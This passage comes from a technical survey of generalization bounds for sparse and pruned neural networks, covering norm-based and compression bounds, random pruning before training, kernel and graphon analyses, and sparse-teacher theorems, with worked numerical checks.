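plus smaller terms, where $W_i$ depends on the widths of the layer. The product of spectral norms ends up with the exponent $q/(q+2)$. The product of about 3,300 for 20 layers with spectral norms of 1.5 then contributes a factor of about 15 at $q=1$ and only 1.5 at $q=0.1$. One can choose $q$ separately for each layer after training, picking whatever gives the lowest bound.

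In the limit where $q$ approaches zero, the margin and the norms drop out of the main term, which leaves

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\widetilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{L}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert A_i\rVert_0}\right),$$

where $\lVert A_i\rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero weights in layer $i$. Bounds that count all the weights have the same form, so at keep rate $p$ the improvement is a factor of $\sqrt p$. Pruning 99 percent of the weights reduces the bound to a tenth. The theorem holds for every network of the given architecture at once, so it also covers masks chosen from the data, whose cost goes into the hidden logarithms.

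The bound is still too large for most pruned networks. With five layers, 10,000 remaining weights and 50,000 examples, the square root is 1, not counting the logarithms and constants. With 1,000 remaining weights, it is 0.32. VC-dimension bounds for sparse networks scale the same way, so the main advance is the treatment of small weights.

Nong and Ledent tested the bound on CIFAR-10 using convolutional networks with three convolutional and five fully connected layers. They added a penalty based on $\lVert A\rVert_q^q$ with $q=0.5$ to the training loss, which pushes many weights towards zero, but did not report pruning the networks. Their bound was much lower than one based on the total number of parameters, and it grew more slowly as they widened the fully connected layers from 400 to 1,000 neurons. These comparisons leave out the logarithmic terms, and Nong and Ledent acknowledge that the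 bounds remain vacuous for large, deep networks.

They also tried a variant that replaces some of the spectral norms with the sizes of activations measured on the training data. This tightened the norm-based part, and the best values of $q$ rose. The networks were therefore sparse enough for counting to help, but a better norm-based estimate could provide some of the same benefit.

### Sparse connections, sparse activations and low rank

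A network can also be sparse because of its architecture rather than pruning. In *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Sparse Neural Networks* (2023), Galanti, Xu and colleagues studied networks in which each neuron receives only a few inputs, as in a convolutional layer. Their bound accounts for the way a convolutional filter reuses the same weights across the image, which is an advantage for such networks.

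According to Nong and Ledent, however, the bound contains a factor of $k^L$, where $k$ is the largest number of connections into any neuron and $L$ is the number of layers. For five layers and nine connections per neuron, this factor is about 59,000. After 90 percent pruning, a fully connected layer with 784 inputs has about 78 connections per neuron, which makes the factor about 3 billion for five layers. The bound therefore suits architectures designed with very few connections per neuron better than pruned ones.

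Muthukumar and Sulam, in *Sparsity-aware Generalization Theory for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), use sparse activations instead. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for an image does not affect the result for that image, as if it had been pruned. If at most 100 neurons in a layer of 1,000 are active for any training image, their bound replaces a factor of $\sqrt{1{,}000}$ with $\sqrt{100}$. The total input to each inactive neuron must be far enough below zero that small changes to the weights do not activate it. Different images activate different neurons, so the network may still need all of its weights.

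Nong and Ledent compare how these approaches scale when every spectral norm is 1, leaving out depth and logarithms. For a 1,000-by-1,000 layer with 10,000 non-zero weights, at most 100 active neurons and 50,000 examples, their formulas give:

| Bound | Contribution of the layer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Count of all weights | $\sqrt{1{,}000^2/n}$ | 4.5 |
| Bartlett and colleagues | $\sqrt{10{,}000\times1{,}000/n}$ | 14 |
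| Muthukumar and Sulam | $\sqrt{10{,}000\times100/n}$ | 4.5 |
| Nong and Ledent | $\sqrt{10{,}000/n}$ | 0.45 |

The comparison favours networks with sparse weights, for which Nong and Ledent designed their bound.

*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) covers networks whose weight matrices have low rank, meaning that the rows of each matrix are all combinations of a few patterns. Deep networks trained by gradient descent often come close to this. For a network with $L$ layers and weight matrices of width $W$ and rank $r$, the number of examples the bound requires grows as $WrL^2$. With five layers, a width of 1,000 and a rank of 10, that is 250,000 examples, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants.

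Low rank and sparsity are different kinds of simplicity. A 1,000-by-1,000 diagonal matrix has only 1,000 non-zero weights but full rank, while a matrix with a million identical weights has rank 1. Pruning can even increase the rank:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Removing one weight can raise a weight matrix's rank from 1 to 2. Pruning a network that was already close to low rank could therefore improve a bound based on the number of non-zero weights but worsen one based on rank.

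### Guarantees for pruning wide networks

The compression theorem does not establish whether a given network can lose many weights without its outputs changing much. To find out, one has to compress it. El Cheairi and colleagues prove that sufficiently wide networks can be pruned this way without retraining, with almost no assumptions about the data.

Their algorithm is a randomized relative of Optimal Brain Damage. It considers replacing a weight $w$ with

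$$t=\begin{cases}w/p&\text{with probability }p,\\0&\text{with probability }1-p,\end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the target keep rate. With $p=0.5$, a weight of 0.4 becomes either 0.8 or 0. At each step, the algorithm picks the weight for which this replacement changes the loss least on average, draws its new value, and continues until it has processed about 99 percent of the weights in the layer.

The average of $t$ is $w$, so the first-order change in the loss averages to zero. Optimal Brain Damage removes the same term by assuming that the network is at a minimum, which usually requires retraining after each round of pruning. Arora and colleagues used the same kind of random replacement for linear classifiers. Here the algorithm serves mainly to prove that a good sparse network exists, since at least one outcome must be as good as the average.

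If $\Phi$ is the dense network, $\hat\Phi$ the pruned one and $\mathcal L$ the expected squared error, the theorem guarantees that

$$\mathcal L(\hat\Phi)\;\le\;\mathcal L(\Phi)+2c_1^{L}\sqrt{\varepsilon\,\mathcal L(\Phi)}+c_1^{2L}\varepsilon.$$

Here $c_1$ is an upper bound on the layers' spectral norms, and $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small if the layers are wide enough. Each pruned layer keeps at most a fraction $0.01+1.01p$ of its weights. The pruned network also includes an operation that shortens any layer output that is too long.

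The data distribution in the theorem can be the training set or the true source of new examples. In the second case, the theorem compares the pruned network's error on new data with the dense network's. But it only limits how much worse the pruned network can be. Its upper bound is never below the dense network's loss, so it cannot explain an improvement.

The width condition is also severe. A wide layer must have far more inputs than outputs:

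$$\frac{\text{outputs}}{\text{inputs}}\;\le\;\frac{p\,(1-\alpha)\,\delta}{\alpha\,(1-p)}\cdot\frac{c_1^2}{c_2^2},$$

where $\alpha\approx0.99$ is the share of weights processed, $\delta$ here is a constant that depends on the desired accuracy, and $c_2$ limits the size of the largest weight relative to the layer's width. For TinyBERT, a small language model, El Cheairi and colleagues measured $c_1\approx5.5$ and $c_2\approx28.4$. At 50 percent sparsity, even with $\delta=1$, a layer would need more than 2,600 times as many inputs as outputs. A layer with 100 outputs would need about 264,000 inputs. An alternative condition lets a layer widen if the next one narrows sharply, but with the same constants that layer would have to narrow by a factor of about 70,000.

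In their experiments, the error that pruning introduced fell as networks became wider at a fixed compression rate. This trend is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem does not cover networks of ordinary shape.

### Bounds low enough to be informative

Some compression bounds do give informative error rates. They come from compressing a trained network as far as possible and measuring the length of the result. The best-known ones are by Zhou and colleagues and by Lotfi and colleagues:

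| Bound | Network or data | Does the method prune? | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | LeNet-5, MNIST | Yes, to 1.5% of the weights | 46% |
| Zhou and colleagues | MobileNet, ImageNet | Yes, by 67% | 96.5% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | LeNet-5, MNIST | No | 11.6% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | No | 58.2% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, after first training on part of the data | CIFAR-10 | No | 16.6% |

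Lotfi and colleagues' method is closer to the random projections of Arora and colleagues than to pruning, and its random directions serve as the helper string. The final network is dense, so its description needs no mask.

Later work has also moved away from counting the weights that survive pruning. For example, the 2026 bound for GPT-2 Small counts active features instead. For pruned networks, the tightest guarantees are probably still the PAC-Bayes bounds of Hayou and colleagues, who reduced the mask's contribution to the bound by learning the mask partly from separate data.

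## A theorem on random pruning before training

The bounds for sparse networks apply to the final weights, regardless of how training produced them, so they can't show how pruning changes what a network learns. In *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably* (January 2023), Hongru Yang and four co-authors instead followed gradient descent from start to finish in a small network with a random mask, and derived a bound on test loss that gets smaller as the mask removes more weights. They published the final version as *Random Pruning Over-parameterized Neural Networks Can Improve Generalization* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025).

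### The data and the network

Each example belongs to one of $K$ classes and consists of two vectors of length $d$. One is the signal, which for class $j$ is $\mu e_j$, with $\mu$ in coordinate $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The other is noise, $\xi$, with $d$ independent Gaussian entries of standard deviation $\sigma_n$. A coin flip decides which vector comes first. With $\mu=1$ and $d=400$, an example of class 2 might be $(0,1,0,\dots,0)$ followed by 400 random numbers.

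All the labels in such data are correct. A network can fit the data by learning the signals or by memorizing the noise in each training example, but only learning the signals also works for new examples.

The network has one hidden layer with $H$ neurons for each class. Its score for class $j$ is

$$F_j(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{H}\Big[\phi\big(\langle w_{j,i}\odot m_{j,i},\,x_1\rangle\big)+\phi\big(\langle w_{j,i}\odot m_{j,i},\,x_2\rangle\big)\Big],\qquad \phi(z)=\max(0,z)^3,$$

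where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two vectors, and $w_{j,i}$ and $m_{j,i}$ are the weights and mask of neuron $i$ for class $j$. The network counts as convolutional because each neuron applies the same weights to both vectors. The mask keeps each weight with probability $p$, independently of everything else, and stays fixed during training. Yang and colleagues chose a cubed ReLU because it separates signal from noise more sharply than an ordinary ReLU, which simplifies the proof.

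The theorems also need the following conditions:

- The dimension $d$ is large, and the number of classes is at most of order $\log d$.
- The number of training examples, $n$, is a power of $\log d$. The proof also uses $n\ge 2K^2\ln(4Kd)$, so that every class gets its share of examples.
- The signal strength $\mu$ is a constant of order $\sigma_n\sqrt d\,\log d$. The signal is then longer than the whole noise vector by a factor of about $\log d$.
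- The number of neurons per class is at least a power of $\log d$.
- The initial weights are Gaussian with a small standard deviation $\sigma_0$, of order $1/(H^4n\mu)$ up to logarithms.
- The learning rate is at most of order $1/\mu^2$, up to logarithms, and the target training loss $\varepsilon$ is a power of $1/d$.

### The two theorems

The theorem on mild pruning requires $p\ge C\log d/H$ for some constant $C$. With probability at least $1-O(1/d)$, gradient descent then brings the training loss down to $\varepsilon$, and

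$$\text{test loss}\;\le\;O(K\varepsilon)+e^{-n^2/p}.$$

The exponential term shrinks as $p$ falls, so the bound improves with pruning until $p$ reaches the threshold.

The theorem on extreme pruning assumes $p$ is of order $1/(KH\log d)$. With probability at least $1-1/\log d$, gradient descent again reaches a training loss of $\varepsilon$, but the test loss is at least of order $\log K$. A network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of $\ln K$, which is 2.30 for ten classes. The proof shows that, with ten classes, the pruned network has a loss of at least $\ln(1+9/e)\approx1.46$ on nearly every new example.

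### How a random mask can spare the signal

The proof of the mild case rests on a difference between the signal, which sits in one coordinate, and the noise, which is spread over all of them:

1. **Masking.** A neuron keeps the signal's coordinate with probability $p$. If it does, it receives the whole signal, and otherwise none of it. Every neuron keeps about $pd$ of the noise coordinates, so the length of the noise it receives falls by a factor of $\sqrt p$.
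2. **Initial weights.** Among the neurons for class $j$ that keep the signal, one has initial weights that happen to match it best. Pruning barely weakens this best match, but the strongest match with the noise also falls by a factor of $\sqrt p$.
3. **Growth.** The gradient of a cubed ReLU grows with the square of its input, so the neuron with the best match pulls far ahead of the others. The signal also has the advantage that about $n/K$ examples share it, while each noise vector occurs only once.
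4. **Convergence.** The neurons that have learned the signals bring the training loss down to $\varepsilon$, while the response to the training noise stays small.
5. **New examples.** The noise in a new example adds a random amount to each neuron's input, with a standard deviation of order $\sigma_0\sigma_n\sqrt{pd}$. This is again $\sqrt p$ times its value in the dense network.

The best neuron pulls ahead quickly. Suppose two neurons start with signal responses of 0.02 and 0.01, and each response grows at a rate proportional to its square. When the stronger response reaches 1, the weaker one is only about 0.02.

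With 150 neurons per class, the effect of the mask is as follows:

| Keep rate $p$ | Expected neurons that keep the signal | Chance that none does | Noise per neuron, relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 37.5 | about $2\times10^{-19}$ | 50% |
| 0.04 | 6 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 22% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.15 | 86% | 3% |

At $p=0.25$, about 37 neurons still receive the full signal, with half as much noise. At $p=0.001$, a class probably has no neuron left that receives its signal.

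Training depends on the best neuron and not on the average one, so Yang and colleagues call arguments based on averages over the neurons misleading. Such averages suggest that pruning does harm. At $p=0.25$, the average response to the signal falls to a quarter, because three-quarters of the neurons no longer receive it, while the response to the noise falls only to a half. The best initial match with the signal falls much less. If 37 of 150 neurons still receive the signal, it falls by about a fifth, because the largest of 150 standard Gaussian draws averages about 2.65 and the largest of 37 averages about 2.13.

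Pruning also slows the memorization of noise. In the proof, memorization time is proportional to $p^{-3/2}$, so at $p=0.25$ memorization takes eight times as long as in the dense network.

The network's response to noise in new examples comes mainly from its initial weights, which training does little to remove from the many coordinates that carry only noise. The standard deviation in step 5 contains the product $\sigma_0\sqrt p$, so halving the size of a dense network's initial weights would improve that part of the bound as much as pruning 75 percent of them. However, smaller initial weights would slow memorization and signal learning equally.

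In the extreme case, the mask removes the signal's coordinate from every neuron of that signal's class. Training can still drive the loss towards zero, because noise vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the network can memorize each one separately. Yang and colleagues conclude that pruned networks can fail because pruning changes how gradient descent learns, not only because they are hard to train or lack expressiveness.

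In this model, however, no choice of the remaining weights could beat chance on new data, even though some choices fit the training data. Neuron outputs are never negative, so a signal that doesn't reach its own class's neurons adds nothing to the correct class's score and can only raise the scores of other classes. The rest of each score comes from noise, which is independent of the class.

### The size of the guaranteed improvement

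The term that improves with pruning is far too small to matter. With two classes, $d=400$ and $n=100$, which is more than the 65 examples the proof needs, $e^{-n^2}$ is about $10^{-4343}$ for the dense network. At $p=0.25$, the term falls to about $10^{-17372}$. Yang and colleagues give 0.001 as a realistic training loss, which makes $K\varepsilon=0.002$. Ignoring the hidden constant, the bound is 0.002 for both networks, and the two values agree to more than 4,000 decimal places.

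The $O(K\varepsilon)$ term dominates for all values of $n$ and $d$ that the theorem allows. Since $n$ must be at least $2K^2\ln(4Kd)$, the term $e^{-n^2}$ shrinks faster than any power of $1/d$, while $\varepsilon$ is a power of $1/d$. Nothing in the theorem indicates that the $O(K\varepsilon)$ term depends on $p$.

The theorem therefore proves that the pruned network's test loss is small and that the bound on this loss is very slightly lower than the dense network's bound, but not that the pruned network has the lower test loss.

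The conditions also leave pruning almost nothing to improve. Yang and colleagues chose the signal strength so that the dense network would generalize well. From the growth rates in the proof, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the time needed to memorize the noise divided by the time needed to learn the signal is

$$\frac nK\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma_n\sqrt{pd}}\right)^3.$$

With $\mu=\sigma_n\sqrt d\,\ln d$ and the numbers above, this ratio is about 10,700 for the dense network, which learns the signal long before it could memorize any noise.

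Pruning could make a real difference if the dense network's ratio were slightly below 1. With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma_n=0.2$, for example, the ratio is 0.78 for the dense network and 6.25 at $p=0.25$. The dense network would then memorize the noise first, while the pruned one would learn the signal first. This calculation is rough, and it assumes noise about 24 times as strong as the theorem allows.

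Researchers have located this kind of transition for dense networks. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives conditions on the sample size, signal strength, noise level and dimension under which a network mainly learns the signal or mainly memorizes noise. Yang and colleagues took their way of splitting each weight vector into signal and noise parts from this paper. *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) proves a similarly sharp transition for ordinary ReLU networks when some training labels are flipped. Neither paper studies pruning. One could prove that pruning helps by showing that a dense network falls on the harmful side of such a transition and its pruned version falls on the other side.

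### Sparse signals and the gap between the theorems

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis needs a sparse signal. Suppose instead that a signal of length 1 is spread evenly over 400 coordinates, with 0.05 in each. At $p=0.25$, a neuron keeps about 100 of them, and the signal reaching it has length 0.5. Pruning also halves the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not improve.

They justify the assumption by noting that ReLU layers in trained networks usually produce sparse outputs, and that different classes tend to activate different neurons. The theorem can therefore be read as describing pruning in the second-to-last layer of a deep network whose earlier layers have already isolated the classes. The assumption fits raw images less well, because no single pixel identifies the class.

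Neither theorem covers the range of sparsities between them. Their keep rates differ by a factor of about $K\log^2d$. With two classes, 150 neurons per class, $d=400$, and the unknown constants set to 1, the mild theorem applies down to $p\approx0.04$ and the extreme theorem applies at $p\approx0.0006$.

At the intermediate keep rate $p=0.01$, the table shows that each class has a 22 percent chance of losing its signal entirely, so a network with ten classes would lose the signal for about two of them on average. It would probably do badly on those two and recognize the others. Yang and colleagues state that they cannot characterize the transition even for this simple data. At keep rates below those in the extreme theorem, they expect generalization to remain poor, and the network also can no longer memorize the noise efficiently.

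### Simulations and image classifiers

The simulations used two classes, with a signal of $+1$ or $-1$ in a single coordinate and 400 coordinates of noise. The network had 150 ordinary ReLU neurons. Yang and colleagues trained it on 100 examples, tested it on 100 more, and averaged the results over 10 runs. For the simulations, they use $p$ for the fraction of weights removed, the opposite of its meaning in the theorems. The results here are given as sparsity:

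- With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the pruned network usually matched the dense one up to 50 percent sparsity and did noticeably better at 30 percent. Beyond 50 percent, its test error rose sharply, although training accuracy remained perfect.
- With a standard deviation of 1, the dense network no longer generalized well, and mild pruning lowered its test error. Errors were high throughout, at roughly 20 to 35 percent.

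These simulations give better evidence than the theorem does that random pruning can help, because they directly compare the test errors of pruned and dense networks. But they do not confirm the theorem, because their noise was too strong to meet its conditions. For $\mu=1$ and $d=400$, the theorem requires a noise standard deviation of about 0.008, and the simulations used 60 to 120 times that. The evidence is also limited, because ten runs with 100 test examples each give a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points when the error is 20 percent, without counting differences between the trained networks. The results varied most where test error was high.

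The final version of the paper keeps the theorems and drops "provably" from the title. It also adds a simulation with four neurons and a noise standard deviation of 1.5. Removing 10 percent of the weights there lowered the test error noticeably. At high sparsity, the training loss stayed very small while the test loss became large, as in the theorem on extreme pruning. With so few neurons, the threshold $\log d/H$ is above 1, so the theorem on mild pruning would probably not cover even the dense network.

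Yang and colleagues expected their theory to hold only loosely on real images. It implies that random pruning should do little harm up to some sparsity, and that beyond that point test accuracy should fall before training accuracy does. Their results fit both predictions. On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons stayed close to the dense network's test accuracy up to 79 percent sparsity. VGG-16 did the same on CIFAR-10 up to 36 percent sparsity, compared with the 20 percent that Frankle and colleagues found for random pruning in 2020. A wide ResNet-20 also matched its dense version up to a threshold. Each result is an average of two or three runs.

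Matching the dense network is a weaker result than beating it, and we would also expect it if the removed weights were simply unnecessary. The image experiments therefore do not test the proposed mechanism. One could test it by measuring how strongly individual neurons respond to signal and noise before and after pruning.

The theorem also covers neither of the effects that Jin and colleagues found, because in its setting every label is correct and the pruned network gets no extra rounds of training.

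Yang and colleagues suggest that practitioners could improve generalization by removing the neurons that respond mainly to noise. This would work in their model, where some neurons learn signals and others do not, but it may be harder in other kinds of trained networks. In a study of modular addition, Liu and Lu found that the same neurons held both the general rule and the memorized labels.

### Random pruning in the kernel regime

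In the theorem, some neurons move far from their initial weights and align with the signals. This is called feature learning. In very wide networks with a suitable scaling, each weight barely moves during training, and the network behaves almost like a linear model. Researchers describe this regime with the neural tangent kernel,

$$\Theta(x,x')=\left\langle\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w},\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w}\right\rangle,$$

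which measures how much a training step on input $x'$ changes the output $f(x)$. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays fixed during training, and the trained network's prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$f(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,y,$$

where $X$ contains the training inputs and $y$ their labels.

Yang and Wang (2022), in *On the Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis of Randomly Pruned Neural Networks*, calculated what random pruning does to this kernel. They considered a ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers and pruned every layer except the first, which receives the inputs. As the layers become infinitely wide, the pruned network's kernel converges to

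$$p^L\,\Theta_\infty(x,x'),$$

where $\Theta_\infty$ is the dense network's kernel. With three hidden layers and $p=0.5$, every entry is one-eighth of its dense value.

This factor appears in $\Theta(x,X)$ and its inverse appears in $\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$, so the two cancel. In this limit, the pruned and dense networks make exactly the same predictions, so random pruning neither helps nor harms generalization. It slows training, but dividing the surviving weights by $\sqrt p$ removes the slowdown.

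For networks of finite width, Yang and Wang proved that the pruned network's kernel is close to the limit if the width is at least of order

$$\max\left(\frac{L^6}{p\,\epsilon^4},\;\frac{L^2}{p^2\epsilon^2}\right),$$

ignoring logarithms, where $\epsilon$ sets the required accuracy. For high accuracy, the left-hand term dominates, and the width must grow in proportion to $1/p$. Keeping a tenth of the weights then takes a network ten times as wide. A layer between two hidden layers has a hundred times as many weights before pruning and ten times as many afterwards, so the guarantee does not give a smaller network than the original dense one.

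One experiment compared dense networks with three hidden layers to versions with half of their weights removed, at widths from 32 to 8,192. As the width increased, the measured kernels of both the pruned and dense networks approached the predicted value. On CIFAR-10, random pruning reduced accuracy less in wider networks. A wide ResNet-20 with 86.6 percent of its weights removed came within 1 percent of the dense network's accuracy.

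The kernel result doesn't contradict the feature-learning theorem. It assumes a different kind of training and leaves the input layer dense, whereas Yang and colleagues prune the weights that connect the inputs to the neurons. Masking the inputs is harder to analyse with kernels because the number of inputs stays fixed as the network grows, so the randomness of the mask may not average out. Yang and Wang, who later worked together on the 2023 theorem, also wrote that they expected the benefits of pruning, including better generalization, to appear in a feature-learning setting.

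### Masks that depend on the weights or the data

The kernel analysis assumes that the mask is independent of the weights, so it does not cover magnitude pruning or SNIP. In *The Graphon Limit Hypothesis*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to include other masks by treating a mask as a graph that links the neurons of one layer to those of the next. They suggest that as the layers widen, the graph settles into a fixed pattern described by a graphon, a function $\mathcal W(u,v)$ that gives the probability of a surviving connection between positions $u$ and $v$ in the two layers. They tested random pruning, SNIP and two other methods at widths from 100 to 2,000, and each method produced its own pattern. Random pruning gives a constant function, which leads back to the kernel that Yang and Wang studied.

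Pham, Ta and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit*, proved this convergence for several methods in a network with one hidden layer. Magnitude pruning of random initial weights has the same constant limit as random pruning, because the sizes of the initial weights carry no information about the task. For a single training example, the SNIP score of the weight from input $i$ to neuron $j$ is proportional to

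$$|x_i|\times(\text{sensitivity of the output to neuron }j)\times|w_{ij}|.$$

SNIP therefore keeps more of the connections from large inputs. Suppose half of the inputs have size 1 and half have size 0.5, all neurons are equally sensitive, and SNIP keeps 20 percent of the connections. It then keeps about 34 percent of the connections from the large inputs and 6 percent of those from the small ones.

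In the data model of Yang and colleagues, the signal coordinate is much larger than any single noise coordinate, so SNIP would probably protect the signal better than a random mask does. But the input factor in SNIP's score is only the input's size, so SNIP would also favour large inputs that had nothing to do with the label.

Pham and colleagues also put the graphon kernel $\mathcal K$ into an existing bound for the kernel regime, in which the expected classification error is at most of order

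$$L\sqrt{\frac{y^\top \mathcal K^{-1}y}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

They compared $y^\top\mathcal K^{-1}y$ for random pruning and SNIP on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. At keep rates of 0.2 and 0.4, the value was much larger for random pruning. At 0.7 and above, the two values were close, and random pruning sometimes had the lower one. They conclude that SNIP generalizes better at high sparsity because it concentrates connections on informative inputs.

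One weakness of this conclusion is that multiplying the kernel by a constant changes the bound but not the kernel's predictions. For a network with three randomly pruned layers and a keep rate of 0.2, pruning multiplies the kernel by $0.2^3$, which makes the main term of the bound about 11 times as large. Some of the difference between the two methods may therefore come from scale alone.

Experiments on ordinary networks also provide evidence against the conclusion. Frankle and colleagues shuffled SNIP's masks within each layer, which destroys any preference for particular inputs, and accuracy did not fall.

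If the target depends on $k$ inputs rather than one, a neuron keeps its connections to all of them with probability $p^k$ under random pruning. The same paper's approximation theorem requires $Hp^k$, the expected number of such neurons, to grow without limit. With 150 neurons and $p=0.25$, on average about 37 neurons keep a given input, but only 0.15 keep all of a given set of five. This does not prove that the network fails, because several neurons could each contribute part of the signal, but it makes random pruning look less safe than it does in the one-coordinate model.

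### Other networks and targets

None of these results extends the feature-learning theorem to deep classifiers. *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* (2026) analyses deep networks that predict a number instead of a class. One step in its proof is that, with high probability, hidden layers with random initial weights allow a good approximation if the output weights are suitable. That step does not require hidden neurons to detect and amplify a signal, whereas the proof by Yang and colleagues depends on this happening.

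*Negative Dependence as a toolbox for machine learning* (2025) compares random ways of choosing which neurons to keep. It assumes that a teacher network with perpendicular weight vectors generates the labels, and that the surviving neurons' output weights are adjusted after pruning. Under these assumptions, a determinantal point process has the lowest expected error on new data among all random selection methods that keep each neuron with the same probability. Such a process tends to avoid choosing similar neurons together. The theorem compares pruned networks only with one another, not with the dense network.

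An analysis can reach stronger conclusions if it assumes that the target depends on few inputs or weights, as in *Pruning is Optimal for Learning Sparse Features in High-Dimensions* (2024), or that the correct mask is already known. Yang and colleagues do not assume a known mask, because a random mask will almost never match the true structure of the data.

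## Results that assume the target is itself sparse

Pruning can provably reduce error when most of the weights it removes should have been zero. In the simplest example, which involves no network, a statistician wants to estimate 1,000 unknown numbers from one reading of each. Each reading equals the true number plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Ten of the true numbers equal 5 and the rest are 0.

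If the statistician uses every reading as it is, each one has an expected squared error of 1, for a total of 1,000. The alternative is to set every reading with an absolute value below 3.72 to zero, which is magnitude pruning with readings in place of trained weights. The cutoff is $\sqrt{2\ln 1000}$, and pure noise exceeds it about once in 5,000 readings. The expected error falls to about 35:

- About 25 comes from fives that the rule removes by mistake. Each five has a 10 percent chance of falling below the cutoff, which costs $5^2=25$.
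- About 7 comes from the noise in the fives that remain.
- About 3 comes from zeros whose noise exceeds the cutoff.

These are the errors themselves and not bounds on them, so here the pruned estimate really is better than the dense one.

The result depends on the target. If every number is 1 or −1, the same rule removes nearly every reading, and the expected error is about 1,027, slightly worse than using them all. The table adds three other methods:

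| Method | Ten fives, 990 zeros | Every number 1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every reading | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Remove readings below 3.72 | 35 | 1,027 |
| Keep ten readings chosen at random | 258 | 1,000 |
| Keep exactly the readings of the non-zero numbers | 10 | 1,000 |
| Multiply every reading by the best constant | 200 | 500 |

Multiplying by a constant shrinks all the readings, much as weight decay shrinks weights. It gives a higher error than pruning when the target is sparse and a lower error when the target is spread evenly. Random pruning beats the dense estimate in the sparse case only because the readings are so noisy that even replacing all of them with zero would reduce the error to 250.

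With this cutoff, pruning beats the dense estimate as long as fewer than about 315 of the 1,000 numbers equal 5 and the rest are 0, so the target does not have to be extremely sparse.

### A sparse teacher and a known mask

Keeping exactly the right readings requires knowing in advance which numbers are non-zero. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Why Lottery Ticket Wins?*, make a similar assumption for neural networks. A teacher network with $K$ ReLU neurons generates the labels:

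$$y=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\langle w_j^*,x\rangle\big)+\text{noise}.$$

Each teacher neuron uses only some of the $d$ inputs, which are independent standard Gaussians. A student network with the same number of neurons learns from $n$ examples. Its mask must keep every connection that the teacher uses, up to a reordering of the neurons, but it may keep others. A mask that removes nothing meets this condition, so the theorems also cover the dense student.

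If $r$ is the average number of connections that each student neuron keeps, the results are as follows:

- **Convexity.** The training loss is convex in a ball around the teacher's weights, so gradient descent can't get stuck there. The radius is a constant minus a multiple of $\sqrt{r/n}$, so removing unnecessary connections enlarges the ball.
- **Speed.** From a starting point inside the ball, the distance to the teacher's weights shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. The guaranteed factor is better for sparser students.
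- **Examples needed.** The guarantee requires a number of examples of order $K^6r$, ignoring logarithms. If each teacher neuron uses 20 of 100 inputs, a student with the exact mask needs a fifth as many as the dense student.

When the labels are noisy, the upper bound on the distance between the student and the teacher grows with $\sqrt{r/n}$, so cutting the connections per neuron from 100 to 20 lowers the bound by a factor of about 2.2.

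In simulations, the number of examples needed did grow in proportion to $r$, and the region of successful starting points shrank in proportion to $\sqrt r$. However, the theorem requires far more data than the simulations used. Students with ten neurons could recover the teacher from 5,000 examples, but with $K = 10$, the $K^6$ in the theorem's sample requirement is a million on its own.

Zhang and colleagues present this as a formal justification of why winning tickets generalize better. The theorems show how many examples are enough, but they do not prove that the dense student fails with fewer. Without label noise, both students recover the teacher exactly once they have enough data. The pruned student therefore has the better guarantee, which makes a lower error plausible but does not prove it.

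### What the known mask assumes away

The main difficulty in pruning is finding the mask. With five neurons that each use 20 of 100 inputs, there are more than $10^{100}$ possible masks. Zhang and colleagues prove separately that magnitude pruning finds a suitable one if there are enough examples. But magnitude pruning requires training the dense network first. If that training needs enough data to distinguish the teacher's zero weights from the others, the dense network may already generalize well, and pruning would then do little to reduce the number of examples needed.

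Finding the mask doesn't always add so much error. In the example with 1,000 numbers, using the readings to choose which numbers to keep raised the error only from 10 to 35, because the fives were easy to distinguish from the noise.

The theorem also assumes that training starts near the teacher's weights. Zhang and colleagues compute such a starting point with a method based on tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions). A winning ticket starts from its original random weights, so the theorem does not explain why those particular values matter.

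Their experiments with imperfect masks are more informative about ordinary pruning. On data from a sparse teacher with five neurons, they chose masks with GraSP, a gradient-based method, after only 20 training steps. Among masks that contained the same share of the teacher's connections, sparser masks gave lower test error.

They then applied iterative magnitude pruning to the same kind of data. With more than 100 training examples, test error fell as sparsity increased, but became large beyond 80 percent. Each teacher neuron used 20 of 100 inputs, so the teacher itself was 80 percent sparse. This is good evidence that pruning helps until it starts to remove connections the target needs.

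On MNIST and CIFAR-10, some pruned networks also did better than dense networks trained on more images. But nobody knows whether a sparse teacher would describe real images well. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the mask from the effect of the repeated training in iterative pruning. Jin and colleagues found that this repeated training was enough to explain the gains on correctly labelled data.

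### Why dense training may miss a sparse target

In *Pruning is Optimal for Learning Sparse Features in High-Dimensions*, Vural and Erdogdu come closer to proving that pruned networks do better than dense ones. In their simplest case, the label is a polynomial of one weighted sum of the inputs, plus noise, and only $s$ of the $d$ inputs have non-zero weights. They also allow the other weights to be small but not zero.

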